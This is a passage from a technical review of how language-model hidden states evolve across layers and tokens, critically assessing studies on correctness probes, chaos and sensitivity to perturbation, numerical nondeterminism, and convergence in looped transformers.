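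Damirchi and colleagues argue that taking differences between layers removes information that stays constant, such as which word is present, and so keeps the classifier from relying on wording. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this, because the updates in one column add up to h(t, L) − h(t, 0), and a network that learned to add them could recover the final state apart from the embedding. In practice, the trained network seems to discard most of the wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measured how well an answer's wording can be reconstructed from the information each classifier passes to its final stage. The state at the last token explained 8.6% of the variation in wording, while the summary of the updates explained 0.7%.

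The same paper argues that subtraction removes too much, because an update may mean different things depending on where it starts. In one of its examples, a statement's hidden state lies in a different region after a supporting context than after a contradicting one. The proposed classifier therefore adds two limited descriptions of location. One assigns the state at the answer's last token to one of 128 regions, and the other records the direction of the states at six layers but not their length.

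The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with classifiers trained only on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

| Information used | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Average on seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| **State at one layer** | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| **Updates only** | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| **Updates, region and direction** | 74.2% | 75.2% |

With other training sets, adding location improved accuracy on unseen benchmarks by 7 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from direction, and adding the region contributed at most about two points. All these versions also include the updates, so the comparison doesn't measure how well location works alone. In a separate test of each of the three kinds of information alone, each identified some correct answers that the other two missed.

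This is good evidence that movement between layers is an incomplete description of what distinguishes correct answers.

### Paths across steps of reasoning

On the token axis, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, follow the states at the boundaries between written steps. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step of its working with the word "Step" and recorded the state just before each of these markers and just before the final answer. The average distances between final-layer states on GSM8K were:

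| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| **First marker to second** | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| **Second-last marker to last** | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| **Last marker to answer** | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The paths of correct and incorrect answers differ little at the start, but correct answers move further near the end. Furuya and Tanimura found a similar pattern in Qwen3, though they measured single tokens.

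Sun and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict, before the model wrote its answer, whether that answer would be correct. Averaged across layers, the AUROC was 0.83 using the late steps and 0.63 using the early ones. With the best layer, the late steps reached 0.85 over three training runs, compared with 0.77 for logit-lens measurements and 0.65 for the number of steps. The result hardly changed when they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers.

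They conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches its last state as well as on the state itself. But the last state alone had an average AUROC of 0.81, and adding the movement raised it by only 0.02. The movement is the difference between two states. A linear classifier given the last state and the movement has essentially the same information as one given both states, so the improvement doesn't show that movement itself matters.

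The classifier doesn't transfer well. Its AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could choose its own format. At least part of the signal is therefore tied to a particular way of writing out solutions. Acting on the predictions was also difficult. When the researchers added another reasoning step to answers that the classifier had flagged, they corrected 26 of 90 wrong answers but made 14 right ones wrong.

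In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, or probe, to estimate the probability of an error or a harmful response from the hidden states, and record its output at every token. The resulting "probe trajectory" is a curve of these probabilities, not a path through the hidden-state space. A second classifier uses properties of the curve, such as its slope and how often it crosses its average.

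The probe's output at single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. To get a more stable curve, Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the highest value that each of the probe's internal features had reached up to that token. Much of the curve's smoothness therefore comes from this calculation and isn't evidence that hidden states change smoothly.

For mathematical errors, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K across seven reasoning models. Using the curve raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 on MATH and 0.20 on GSM8K when training and test questions came from the same benchmark. Some of the larger gain on GSM8K may come from reversing the probe's ranking, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.31 ranks answers backwards and a second classifier trained on labelled answers can correct this. For the Qwen and Llama models, a classifier trained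 on one benchmark gave no improvement on the other.

Mathematical errors could be predicted almost as well after 5% of the reasoning as at any later point. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. But a classifier could also predict failure that early by detecting that the question is hard, without detecting anything wrong with the reasoning.

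### Hard questions and bad answers

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A score of 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over equal numbers of answers to both. But this score depends only on the question, so it doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

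He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, measured how much this matters. They generated 32 answers to each question with four models and trained a classifier on hidden states about 15% of the way through the answers. They then calculated the AUROC both across questions and within each question that had at least one correct and one incorrect answer:

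| | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| **MATH-500** | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| **Logic puzzles** | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the early signal disappears once the question is fixed. The main exception was a reasoning model on GSM8K, which scored 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them. In another test, He and colleagues cut answers short, added "The answer is", and let the model finish 128 times. Near the start, hardly any completions were correct, but a classifier could already predict whether the original answer would be correct. The hidden states there contained information about the likely outcome but not enough working to produce the answer.

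The other studies differ in how much this problem affects them:

| Study | What it compares | Can question difficulty raise the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Furuya and Tanimura | Answers to different questions | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers to different questions | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | One answer to each question | Yes |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Answers to different questions | Yes, especially after 5% of the reasoning |
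| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning steps from different questions | Partly, because one answer can contain both good and bad steps |
| Damirchi and colleagues | Possible answers to the same question | No |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | Possible answers to the same question | No |

A result can be right even if it doesn't control for question difficulty. Sun and colleagues' AUROC rises from 0.63 early to 0.83 late, so the difficulty detectable in the early steps can't account for all of the late result. For StALT, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K has an AUROC of 0.77 from the first quarter of the tokens and 0.84 from the whole text, so question difficulty could explain more of that result. Furuya and Tanimura generated five answers to each question, so one could repeat their comparison among answers to the same question. The length check doesn't replace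 this, because two questions can differ in difficulty even when their answers are equally long.

Comparing supplied answers to the same question avoids the problem, but the answers can differ in style or length. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* left out two benchmarks because choosing the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time. These comparisons also show how a model processes answers someone else wrote, which may differ from how it makes its own mistakes.

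He and colleagues did find a signal within questions later in the answers. They divided each answer into phases by relative progress, because the third step might be preparation in one solution and the main calculation in another. They trained classifiers on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In the last phase, AUROCs within questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. The hidden states therefore contain information about the quality of a particular answer, but it is clearest near the end, when the working may already include the result.

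### From prediction to dynamics

A high AUROC within questions shows that a measurement contains information about whether an answer is correct, but not that the path follows a dynamical law. Such a law would have to apply to incorrect answers as well, because the same network produces both. A path could follow a law exactly and still contain no information about correctness. A classifier could also predict correctness perfectly from states in shuffled order.

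How well a state predicts the outcome does not show how much it influences the outcome. To test this influence, He and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B's states during generation by adding the directions that their classifiers associated with correct answers. Doing this in all phases raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%, and doing it only in the first phase raised accuracy to 83.3%. Doing it only in the last phase did not change accuracy, even though the classifiers predicted correctness best there.

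They made these changes at the final layer, so the changes could affect the rest of the answer only through the tokens the model wrote. An early change leaves more tokens where a different choice can affect the answer than a late one does.

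## Perturbing a run and following the difference along each axis

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable if tiny differences in its starting state grow. To test a language model for this, researchers run it twice on the same prompt, change one run very slightly, and measure how far apart the hidden states end up. They can follow the difference through the layers or across the generated text. Jaca and colleagues did both and concluded that the model they studied shows signs of chaos.

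That model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each hidden state. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The researchers added a random vector of fixed length r to the prompt's embeddings, then generated text by greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. They usually set r to 0.00035 or 0.0004. A much larger change could alter the first generated token, which would amount to comparing two different prompts, while a much smaller one would be lost among the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic.

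### What each part of a layer does to a difference

Let δ be the difference between the two runs' states as they enter a layer. The layer first normalizes each state x by dividing it by S, the root mean square of its entries. For small differences, this removes the part of δ along x and divides the rest by S. If x is (30, 40), S is about 35. A difference of (0.6, 0.8) points along x and vanishes, while a difference of (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to x and shrinks from length 1 to 0.028. Jaca and colleagues conclude that normalization counteracts the stretching in the rest of the layer. But it shrinks differences at right angles to x only if S is above 1. They put typical activation values between 0.5 and 1, and with values that small, normalization would enlarge these differences unless a few very large entries raised S above 1.

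In attention, δ changes both the values being averaged and their weights. A weighted average of differences is never longer than the longest of them, so Jaca and colleagues attribute amplification beyond what the value and output matrices produce to the changing weights. These weights respond to δ unless a token attends to only one position, and the measured attention was far from that case.

At every layer, attention could increase the length of a difference, measured over the whole text, by a factor above 1. This factor grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, which can happen even when the attention weights stay fixed. Suppose 100 tokens all attend only to the first token. A difference of length 1 in that token's value vector then appears in all 100 outputs. The difference now has length 10 over the whole text, but still has length 1 at each token.

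The feedforward network acts on each token separately. Its largest stretching factor was above 1 at every layer, and its average over random directions was above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers. Both increased towards the top. Jaca and colleagues approximate the average squared stretch as

F_down · ( F_gate · d + F_up · s ).

The three F's measure the sizes of the network's weight matrices. One matrix computes a gate, another computes the signal that the gate multiplies, and the third maps the product back to the residual stream. The number s is the mean square of the gate's values, and d is the mean square of the product's response to a change in the gate's input. The approximation follows the exact measurement closely, except in the second and third layers.

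Finally, the residual connection adds the old difference back. If J is the combined effect of normalization and the attention or feedforward block after it, the new difference is δ + Jδ, and

‖δ + Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2 δ·Jδ.

The difference can shrink only if the last term is negative, meaning the block's response points partly against δ. If δ is (1, 0), a response of (0, 0.5) increases its length to 1.12, while a response of (−0.5, 0) reduces it to 0.5. Jaca and colleagues list residual connections in their abstract among the parts that promote stability, but their analysis supports a weaker claim, that these connections preserve differences, including the part that normalization removed. The opposing updates that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama would make the last term negative.

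To see the combined effect of these parts, Jaca and colleagues made small changes around a single token and followed them through the full stack. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. Jaca and colleagues suggest that it shrinks because the model is narrowing its prediction to one next token. It shrinks even though the feedforward networks have the greatest capacity to stretch near the top. A network's largest stretching factor applies only along one direction, and the actual difference may point in another. The layer-axis results were similar in Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

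In the middle layers, the size of the difference was proportional to r to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change nearly doubled the later difference. Any smooth computation responds this way to a small enough change. The exponent therefore justifies a linear analysis, but it isn't evidence of chaos, which depends on how differences grow with the number of steps. For very small r, the difference stopped falling at about 0.0005, which is the spacing between neighbouring 16-bit numbers from 0.5 to 1. The values of r in the text experiments are slightly below this floor, although the early layers enlarge a change before it reaches the middle layers.

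### More stretching in each layer, little more in the stack

Farid measured how training changes this stretching, using two Pythia models saved at different stages of training. For each layer, he estimated the largest factor by which it stretches any small difference in the states of a 16-token text. He took the logarithm and subtracted the growth of the states, so a value of 0 means a difference grows only as fast as the state does. He also computed the exponent of the whole stack, without that subtraction, and averaged the results over eight prompts.

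| | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Pythia-160M, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Average exponent of single layers, beyond state growth** | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| **Exponent of the whole stack, per layer** | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| **Coherence between layers** | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Training made individual layers much more sensitive but changed the sensitivity of the whole stack far less. In Pythia-70M, the stack's exponent had nearly settled after 3% of training, while the single layers' exponents were still rising at the end. The coherence in the last row is the logarithm of the stack's largest stretching factor divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretching factor. It is 1 if each layer's most stretched direction lines up, on output, with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the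 second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a difference tenfold, but together they leave every difference unchanged, so the coherence is 0.

In the trained Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the most stretched difference grows about a thousandfold. With perfect coherence, it would grow by a factor of around 50 trillion. Farid's averages also imply that the hidden states themselves become a few hundred times longer, so even the most stretched difference grows by a factor of about ten at most relative to the state.

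Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, for stacks of layers that differ from one another. It is the finite-time exponent of a very small change made at one layer and measured at a later one. They ran a 40-layer Qwen model on the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one of the 5,120 coordinates of one token at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39. They then compared the change in each coordinate one layer later with the original change. Shallow layers mostly shrank the change and deep layers often enlarged it, so Li and colleagues describe the deep layers as chaotic.

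This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Jaca and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. If a change of 1 in one coordinate becomes a change of 0.9 in all 5,120, Li and colleagues count every coordinate as converging, even though the total length of the difference has grown 64-fold.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of activations to zero at every layer, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They call this sensitivity to initial conditions, but intervening at every layer changes the rule that updates the state as well as the starting state. The fall in accuracy shows that the change harmed the model, but not that nearby states separate exponentially.

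### Along the text, a quiet period and then a jump

For the token axis, Jaca and colleagues compared the two runs' final-layer states as the model generated text, using a sliding window of 16 tokens. In about 90% of pairs, both runs first produced the same tokens while the distance between their hidden states stayed small. Sometimes the distance shrank, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance rose quickly until it levelled off.

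The token bottleneck explains this shape. Until the top-ranked token changes, the inputs to the two runs differ only in the prompt's embeddings. The altered keys and values from the prompt stay in the cache, and the model reads them again at every new token, so the small disturbance acts throughout the run rather than only once.

Jaca and colleagues tried to fit exponential growth to the distances, as one would for a chaotic system, but the fits were generally poor. They therefore also counted how many tokens the runs shared before their first difference, with fewer shared tokens indicating greater sensitivity. Some other distance measures rose more gradually, as did distances between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarize whole sentences. The researchers attribute the smoother rise to averaging, since a sentence with one changed word is still mostly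 the same.

### Rounding errors do the same

Texts can also diverge without any deliberate change, because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes the order of operations matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The outputs differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

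In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One of the models they tested was a 7-billion-parameter relative of the model that Jaca and colleagues used. This model's outputs differed between set-ups for over 90% of the MATH-500 problems in BF16, a common 16-bit format, but for 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), while "have" was slightly more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%).

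The exact condition for such a switch is simple. Suppose token a leads token b by a gap of g logits, and rounding changes their logits by e_a and e_b. Then b overtakes a if

e_b − e_a > g.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested why changing numerical precision changes the generated text by comparing BF16 with another 16-bit format, FP16. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 school maths problems. Where the texts split, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In comparable steps from texts that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was about the same in both groups, so they differed mainly in how close the top two tokens were. Du and colleagues use accumulated error to explain the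 29 splits where the gap was at least 0.001.

Comparing BF16 with FP32 also gives a rough test of whether differences grow exponentially. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits, which makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller. If differences doubled every ten tokens, the extra digits would delay the split by only 160 tokens. If runs instead split whenever they meet a gap smaller than a roughly constant error, splits should become thousands of times rarer. The results of Yuan and colleagues are closer to the second prediction, since most FP32 runs never split, even though answers could be thousands of tokens long. Very slow exponential growth, with differences doubling over many hundreds of tokens, would also fit these results.

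### Limiting how far attention can look back

To test the role of attention, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, including itself. The time until the two runs first chose different tokens didn't change steadily with w:

| Attention window | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **One token** | The runs never separate | No information passes between tokens |
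| **Very small** | They separate almost at once | The altered prompt tokens dominate |
| **Intermediate** | They never separate | The larger context weakens the effect until the prompt is out of reach |
| **Large** | They separate after a delay | The altered prompt stays within reach |

If the limit applies to each attention layer separately, information can travel at most w − 1 tokens per layer, or 28(w − 1) tokens through the whole stack. After that many identical generated tokens, the altered prompt can no longer affect the computation, so the two runs are exactly the same from then on. In a chaotic system, the difference would keep growing.

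Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth, but the test doesn't establish that attention makes the difference grow with each token. It shows that the difference can reach later tokens only through attention as long as both runs choose the same tokens, and the architecture already implies this.

### Recurrence and dimension

A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which a system's states are close together. A path that repeats itself exactly produces long diagonal lines. In a chaotic system, such as Lorenz's simplified model of atmospheric convection, the path often follows an earlier stretch for a while, then leaves it, which produces short diagonals.

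Jaca and colleagues drew these plots for single texts, setting the threshold so that 3% or 5% of all pairs counted as close. At the first layer, the plots consisted mostly of isolated points and looked like noise. At the last layer, they had many short diagonals and solid blocks, which the researchers take as a sign of chaos. The blocks often matched passages about one topic. Some plots also had grids, which the researchers traced to lists and repeated templates in the text.

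The diagonals may also come from the text. Two passages with similar wording would give states that are similar for a few tokens and then differ. The same could happen when a model processes a human-written article, where its hidden states don't determine the next word. Noise may also break up the diagonals. Farid analysed an oscillator whose undisturbed motion is periodic. Adding noise reduced the share of marked points on diagonals from 97% to 48%, and more noise reduced it to 42%. For GPT-2, the share fell from 67% at a temperature of 0.3 to 32% at 0.9 and 17% at 1.6. Broken diagonals can therefore come from periodic motion with noise as well as from chaos.

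Jaca and colleagues estimated dimension by counting how many pairs of states lie within a distance ε of each other. Halving ε halves the count for points along a line and quarters it for points on a surface. Chaotic attractors typically have a dimension that is not a whole number. First-layer states behaved like random vectors, except that repeated tokens gave identical points. Last-layer states had a far lower dimension than the 1,536 available. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern at the last layer but barely affected the first.

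Jaca and colleagues conclude that random token choices suppress chaos. But sampling also changes the words and usually makes the text less repetitive, which could raise the dimension by itself. In an appendix, they report that the model's vocabulary embeddings also have a much lower dimension than random vectors. These embeddings are a fixed list with no order in time, so a low dimension alone is not evidence of dynamics. The exact value also depends on the distance measure, and they treat it only as a sign of structure.

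### How strong is the case for chaos?

Jaca and colleagues base their claim mainly on sensitivity to small changes, boundedness and recurrence. Boundedness is weak evidence, because normalization limits the model's final states and cosine distance cannot exceed 2. The recurrence plots have other plausible explanations. The claim therefore depends mostly on sensitivity, which is real but comes from discrete choices.

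When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch the greedy choice and lead to a different text. One such split isn't chaos. A long text passes many near-ties, which is how 1,000 runs with two versions at the first split could end as 80 different texts. This makes the exact text hard to predict in practice. The classical Lyapunov exponent, however, describes the growth of infinitely small differences. For any fixed number of tokens, a small enough change never alters a greedy choice unless two tokens are exactly tied.

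Li and colleagues also define an exponent for generation, using the embeddings of the whole text as the state, but they report no measurements. A small enough change to the prompt would leave every generated token the same, so the difference after m tokens would still be the original change and the exponent would be zero. Farid cites Jaca and colleagues on the divergence of nearby texts but says that nobody has measured the exponent along the token axis.

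Strict chaos also requires motion that never repeats. Under greedy decoding with a fixed window, the text must eventually loop, so any irregular stretch is temporary, though it could be extremely long.

A more direct test would give both runs the same tokens after the point where they would otherwise have split. If the distance between their hidden states kept growing, the model would be amplifying the difference internally. If it stayed small, the separation would depend on the different tokens. The quiet period in 90% of pairs is a short version of this test, and it favours the second explanation.

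Jaca and colleagues describe their results as evidence for the possibility of chaos, and say they can't estimate the exponent robustly because tokens are discrete. They studied divergence, recurrence and dimension along the text mainly in one small, distilled model, although a second model behaved similarly in the attention-window test. They recommend using exponents and dimensions to compare layers and settings, not as precise constants.

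They also conclude that a single hidden vector does not adequately describe the model's state. Distances between single vectors fluctuated strongly and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning, while distances between windows of several tokens gave clearer curves. They therefore compare the model to a delay system, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past. This conclusion agrees with the architecture, in which each new column depends on the whole cache, though noisy distances alone wouldn't prove it.

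### Exponents per layer and per token

The exponent per layer can't be converted into an exponent per token by multiplying it by the number of layers. The top of one column is not the input to the next, so the growth factors of successive columns don't simply multiply. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and an exponent of 0.58 per layer, this calculation would give an exponent of about 7 per token, and a difference would grow about a millionfold in two tokens.

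The exponents also depend on different choices by the researcher:

- **Starting size.** Along the layers, a small difference stays proportional to the initial change, so the starting size cancels out. Along the tokens, a switch takes the distance to about the same level however small it was before. If it goes from 0.0001 to 1 over 50 tokens, the exponent is 0.18. If it starts at 0.000001 and the switch happens at the same token, the exponent is 0.28.
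- **Scale.** A token-axis exponent compares distances at one layer, but a layer-axis exponent compares distances at different layers, which may have different scales. Multiplying the top state by 10 would leave the model's predictions practically unchanged, because the final normalization removes the factor. It would still add 0.19 to the exponent of a 12-layer stack.
- **Randomness.** The layers are deterministic, while ordinary text generation draws tokens at random. Two runs with the same prompt can then separate without any disturbance, so a token-axis exponent also depends on whether both runs use the same random numbers.

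## Models rebuilt so that the layer map repeats or the hidden state is fed back

A standard transformer applies a different map at each layer and has no direct link between the top-layer states of neighbouring tokens. Researchers have built models that repeat the layer map or add the link, usually to get better predictions from the same weights or the same data. Researchers can also use these models to see what a path does with either change.

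### Recurrent networks, where one vector is the state

Recurrent neural networks have both parts by design. With x(t) for the newest input, their rule is

h(t) = F( h(t−1), x(t) ).

The network has no cache, so h(t−1) holds everything it retains about the past. If the input stays constant, the same map applies at every step, and its fixed points are well defined.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) search for fixed points by numerically minimizing q(x) = ½‖G(x)‖², where G(x) is the velocity of the state x. This quantity is zero only where the state doesn't move. Running a network finds only the stable fixed points, because the state moves away from the others. Minimizing q also finds saddles and slow points, where the state almost stops.

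Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and Sussillo and Barak checked that nearby states return to them. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As an input pulse was gradually strengthened, the network's path came closer to a saddle until it crossed to a different memory.

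Even here, the fixed points depend on the input. A constant input selected which of 51 sine wave frequencies a second network produced. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which did not exist under the other inputs. In text, the input changes from word to word, so *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) sets it to zero before searching for fixed points. These fixed points show where the state would go if the words stopped, but while the network is reading, each word pushes the state somewhere else.

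### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies one block of layers several times before it predicts a token. The block has the same weights in every loop, so the update rule is autonomous, meaning it doesn't change from one loop to the next. Researchers can also run more loops than the model used in training to see where the hidden state's path goes.

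In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops each on 256 GSM8K questions with their reference solutions. For every layer in the looped block, they measured how far its state in each loop was from its state in the 128th.

| Model | Layers in the block | Usual loops in training | Path over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
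| **Ouro 1.4B** | 24 | 4 | keeps drifting |
| **Huginn** | 4 | 32 | converges |
| **Retrofitted Llama** | 6 | 32 | converges |
| **Parcae 770M** | 6 | 8 | converges |

Distance is measured to the state at the 128th loop, so it is zero there whether or not the path converges. The evidence for convergence is that the distance fell within the first few loops in three models. Ouro's steps from one loop to the next also became small, but steps can shrink towards zero without the path converging. For example, the sum of steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit.

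In these models, the state after a given layer converges over repeated loops, but the states after different layers can remain different. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 3. Starting from 0, the block's output is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6, while the value after the halving layer approaches 3. In the limit, the path alternates between 6 and 3, with each layer giving the same output on every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the whole block reaches a fixed point, so does every layer in it. The path through the layers therefore ends in a cycle one block long.

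The three convergent models use input injection, feeding the original representation of the text into the block again at every loop, but Ouro does not. In 12-layer models with random weights, every design was unstable without input injection and most were stable with it, though Ouro's arrangement of normalization was unstable either way. One of the unstable designs seemed to converge when Blayney and colleagues measured the angle between states, but only because the state kept growing, as it does in standard stacks.

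They also varied stability directly by replacing the part of a small Parcae model that carries the state from loop to loop with multiplication by a single number ρ. They trained this model with at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the length of the state and the perplexity stayed steady when the model ran more loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose.

Models with the same architecture can respond differently to extra loops depending on how they were trained. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five loops. Training normally traces the prediction error back through the entire computation to decide how to change the weights. Running the trained model for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when the error had been traced through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had been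 traced through only the last two. This is probably because full tracing can fit the early loops to a computation that ends at the fifth, whereas short tracing favours a block that works from whatever state it receives.

### Columns that depend on other columns

Huang and colleagues define the state as the hidden states at all positions together with their keys and values, so even with looping, a single position holds only part of it. For any one token, the earlier tokens act as an outside input that changes from loop to loop until their states settle.

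They prove that this need not prevent convergence. If the earlier tokens' keys and values converge, and the current token's update shrinks the difference between any two values of its state by a fixed factor, the current token also converges. It reaches the same point whether the earlier tokens converge alongside it or beforehand. For example, if each loop replaces h₂ with 0.5·h₂ + h₁, and h₁ approaches 4, then h₂ approaches 8, as it would if h₁ had been 4 from the start.

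One way to test convergence is to keep only the final loop's keys and values for earlier tokens and have later tokens read those in every loop. If the states have settled, this substitution should have little effect. Huang and colleagues report that it barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but causes Ouro's to collapse. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of loops and full tracing, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. The test complements distance measurements by showing whether the remaining movement in the states affects the answers.

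Tokens take different numbers of loops to settle. Huang and colleagues count a Huginn token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% in every further loop. The number of loops correlates only weakly with the token's position (0.14), and some tokens settle before earlier tokens in the sequence that they can attend to. This can happen if the remaining changes in the earlier token's state have little effect on the later token.

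For a few tokens, the hidden state never settles. Huginn's developers had noticed "orbits", where the state circles, and "sliders", where it drifts steadily. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set. In Huginn, 0.02% of tokens did not settle when the question came without a system prompt (general instructions placed before it). A long system prompt describing Huginn's character raised this to 0.14%, but padding of the same length raised it to only 0.05%, so the prompt's wording seems to matter as well as its length. In the retrofitted Llama, the share was below 0.01%.

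These rates depend on a generous definition of settling. A token counted as settled if, in at least 90% of the loops, its state had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last one. That allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a small orbit would also count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at plots and warn that the exact rates depend on them, although orbits and sliders were rare at every setting they tried. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that orbits might support computation or might be disturbances that fade slowly.

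### Same accuracy, different dynamics

Much smaller looped models allow a more exact analysis. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with a single input token and a state that was usually 16 numbers. The token carried positive or negative evidence, and the network had to report the sign, sometimes after the evidence had disappeared. Fifteen networks all reached 100% accuracy.

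Kim then tested how a stored decision changed as the evidence against it grew stronger. In some networks, the fixed point for that decision met a saddle and both disappeared (a fold). In another, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state circled around it about once every 42 loops. Of ten random starts of one design, five produced folds, one produced circling, one kept its fixed point at every strength of evidence tested, and three had only one stable state. Accuracy did not reflect these differences. The state could circle even though every network had a linear part that shrinks it, so the kind of condition that ρ controls in the Parcae experiment does not by itself guarantee that the state settles.

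For a fold, the theory predicts that the number of loops needed to change the decision is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the amount by which the evidence exceeds the critical level. Dividing ε by four therefore doubles the number of loops. Let λ be the factor by which the slowest-decaying disturbance is multiplied on each loop. The number of loops at ε above the critical level, multiplied by 1 − λ at ε below it, should approach π as ε shrinks. Kim measured this product as 3.146 ± 0.017 in seven networks.

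This is a proper bifurcation analysis, a study of how fixed points appear, disappear or lose stability as an input changes. It requires a map that can be repeated as many times as needed. But the networks are tiny and never have to combine information from several tokens. They were also trained with a penalty on movement, which makes fixed points more likely.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes "attractor models", which start from a first guess at the output and refine it with the same module until another application would change it very little. The final state is therefore close to a fixed point by construction.

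Looped models can have layer functions similar to those of standard models, but this is not evidence that a standard stack has a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads at each layer and compared the pattern in each loop with that of a standard model. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama (a standard Llama retrained to loop some of its layers), 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Yet Huginn converges without this resemblance, while Ouro has some of it and keeps drifting. The retrofitted Llama's fixed points belong to a block trained to repeat, and the original Llama applies that block only once.

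### Feeding the top state back with the token

On the token axis, the missing part is a direct connection from one top-layer state to the next column. The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues built supplies it. The model sends the chosen token and the previous top-layer state back to the bottom of the stack together:

u(t) = W_H h(t−1, L) ⊙ σ( W_G e(t) ).

Here u(t) is the input to the first layer, e(t) is the embedding of the newest token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the hidden state contributes (2, −4) and the token's gate is (0.5, 0.25), the input is (1, −1). The token therefore determines how much of each entry from the hidden state reaches the first layer. Wang and colleagues chose this form because, with a simple sum, the model might not use the hidden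 state, though a smaller experiment showed no sign of this.

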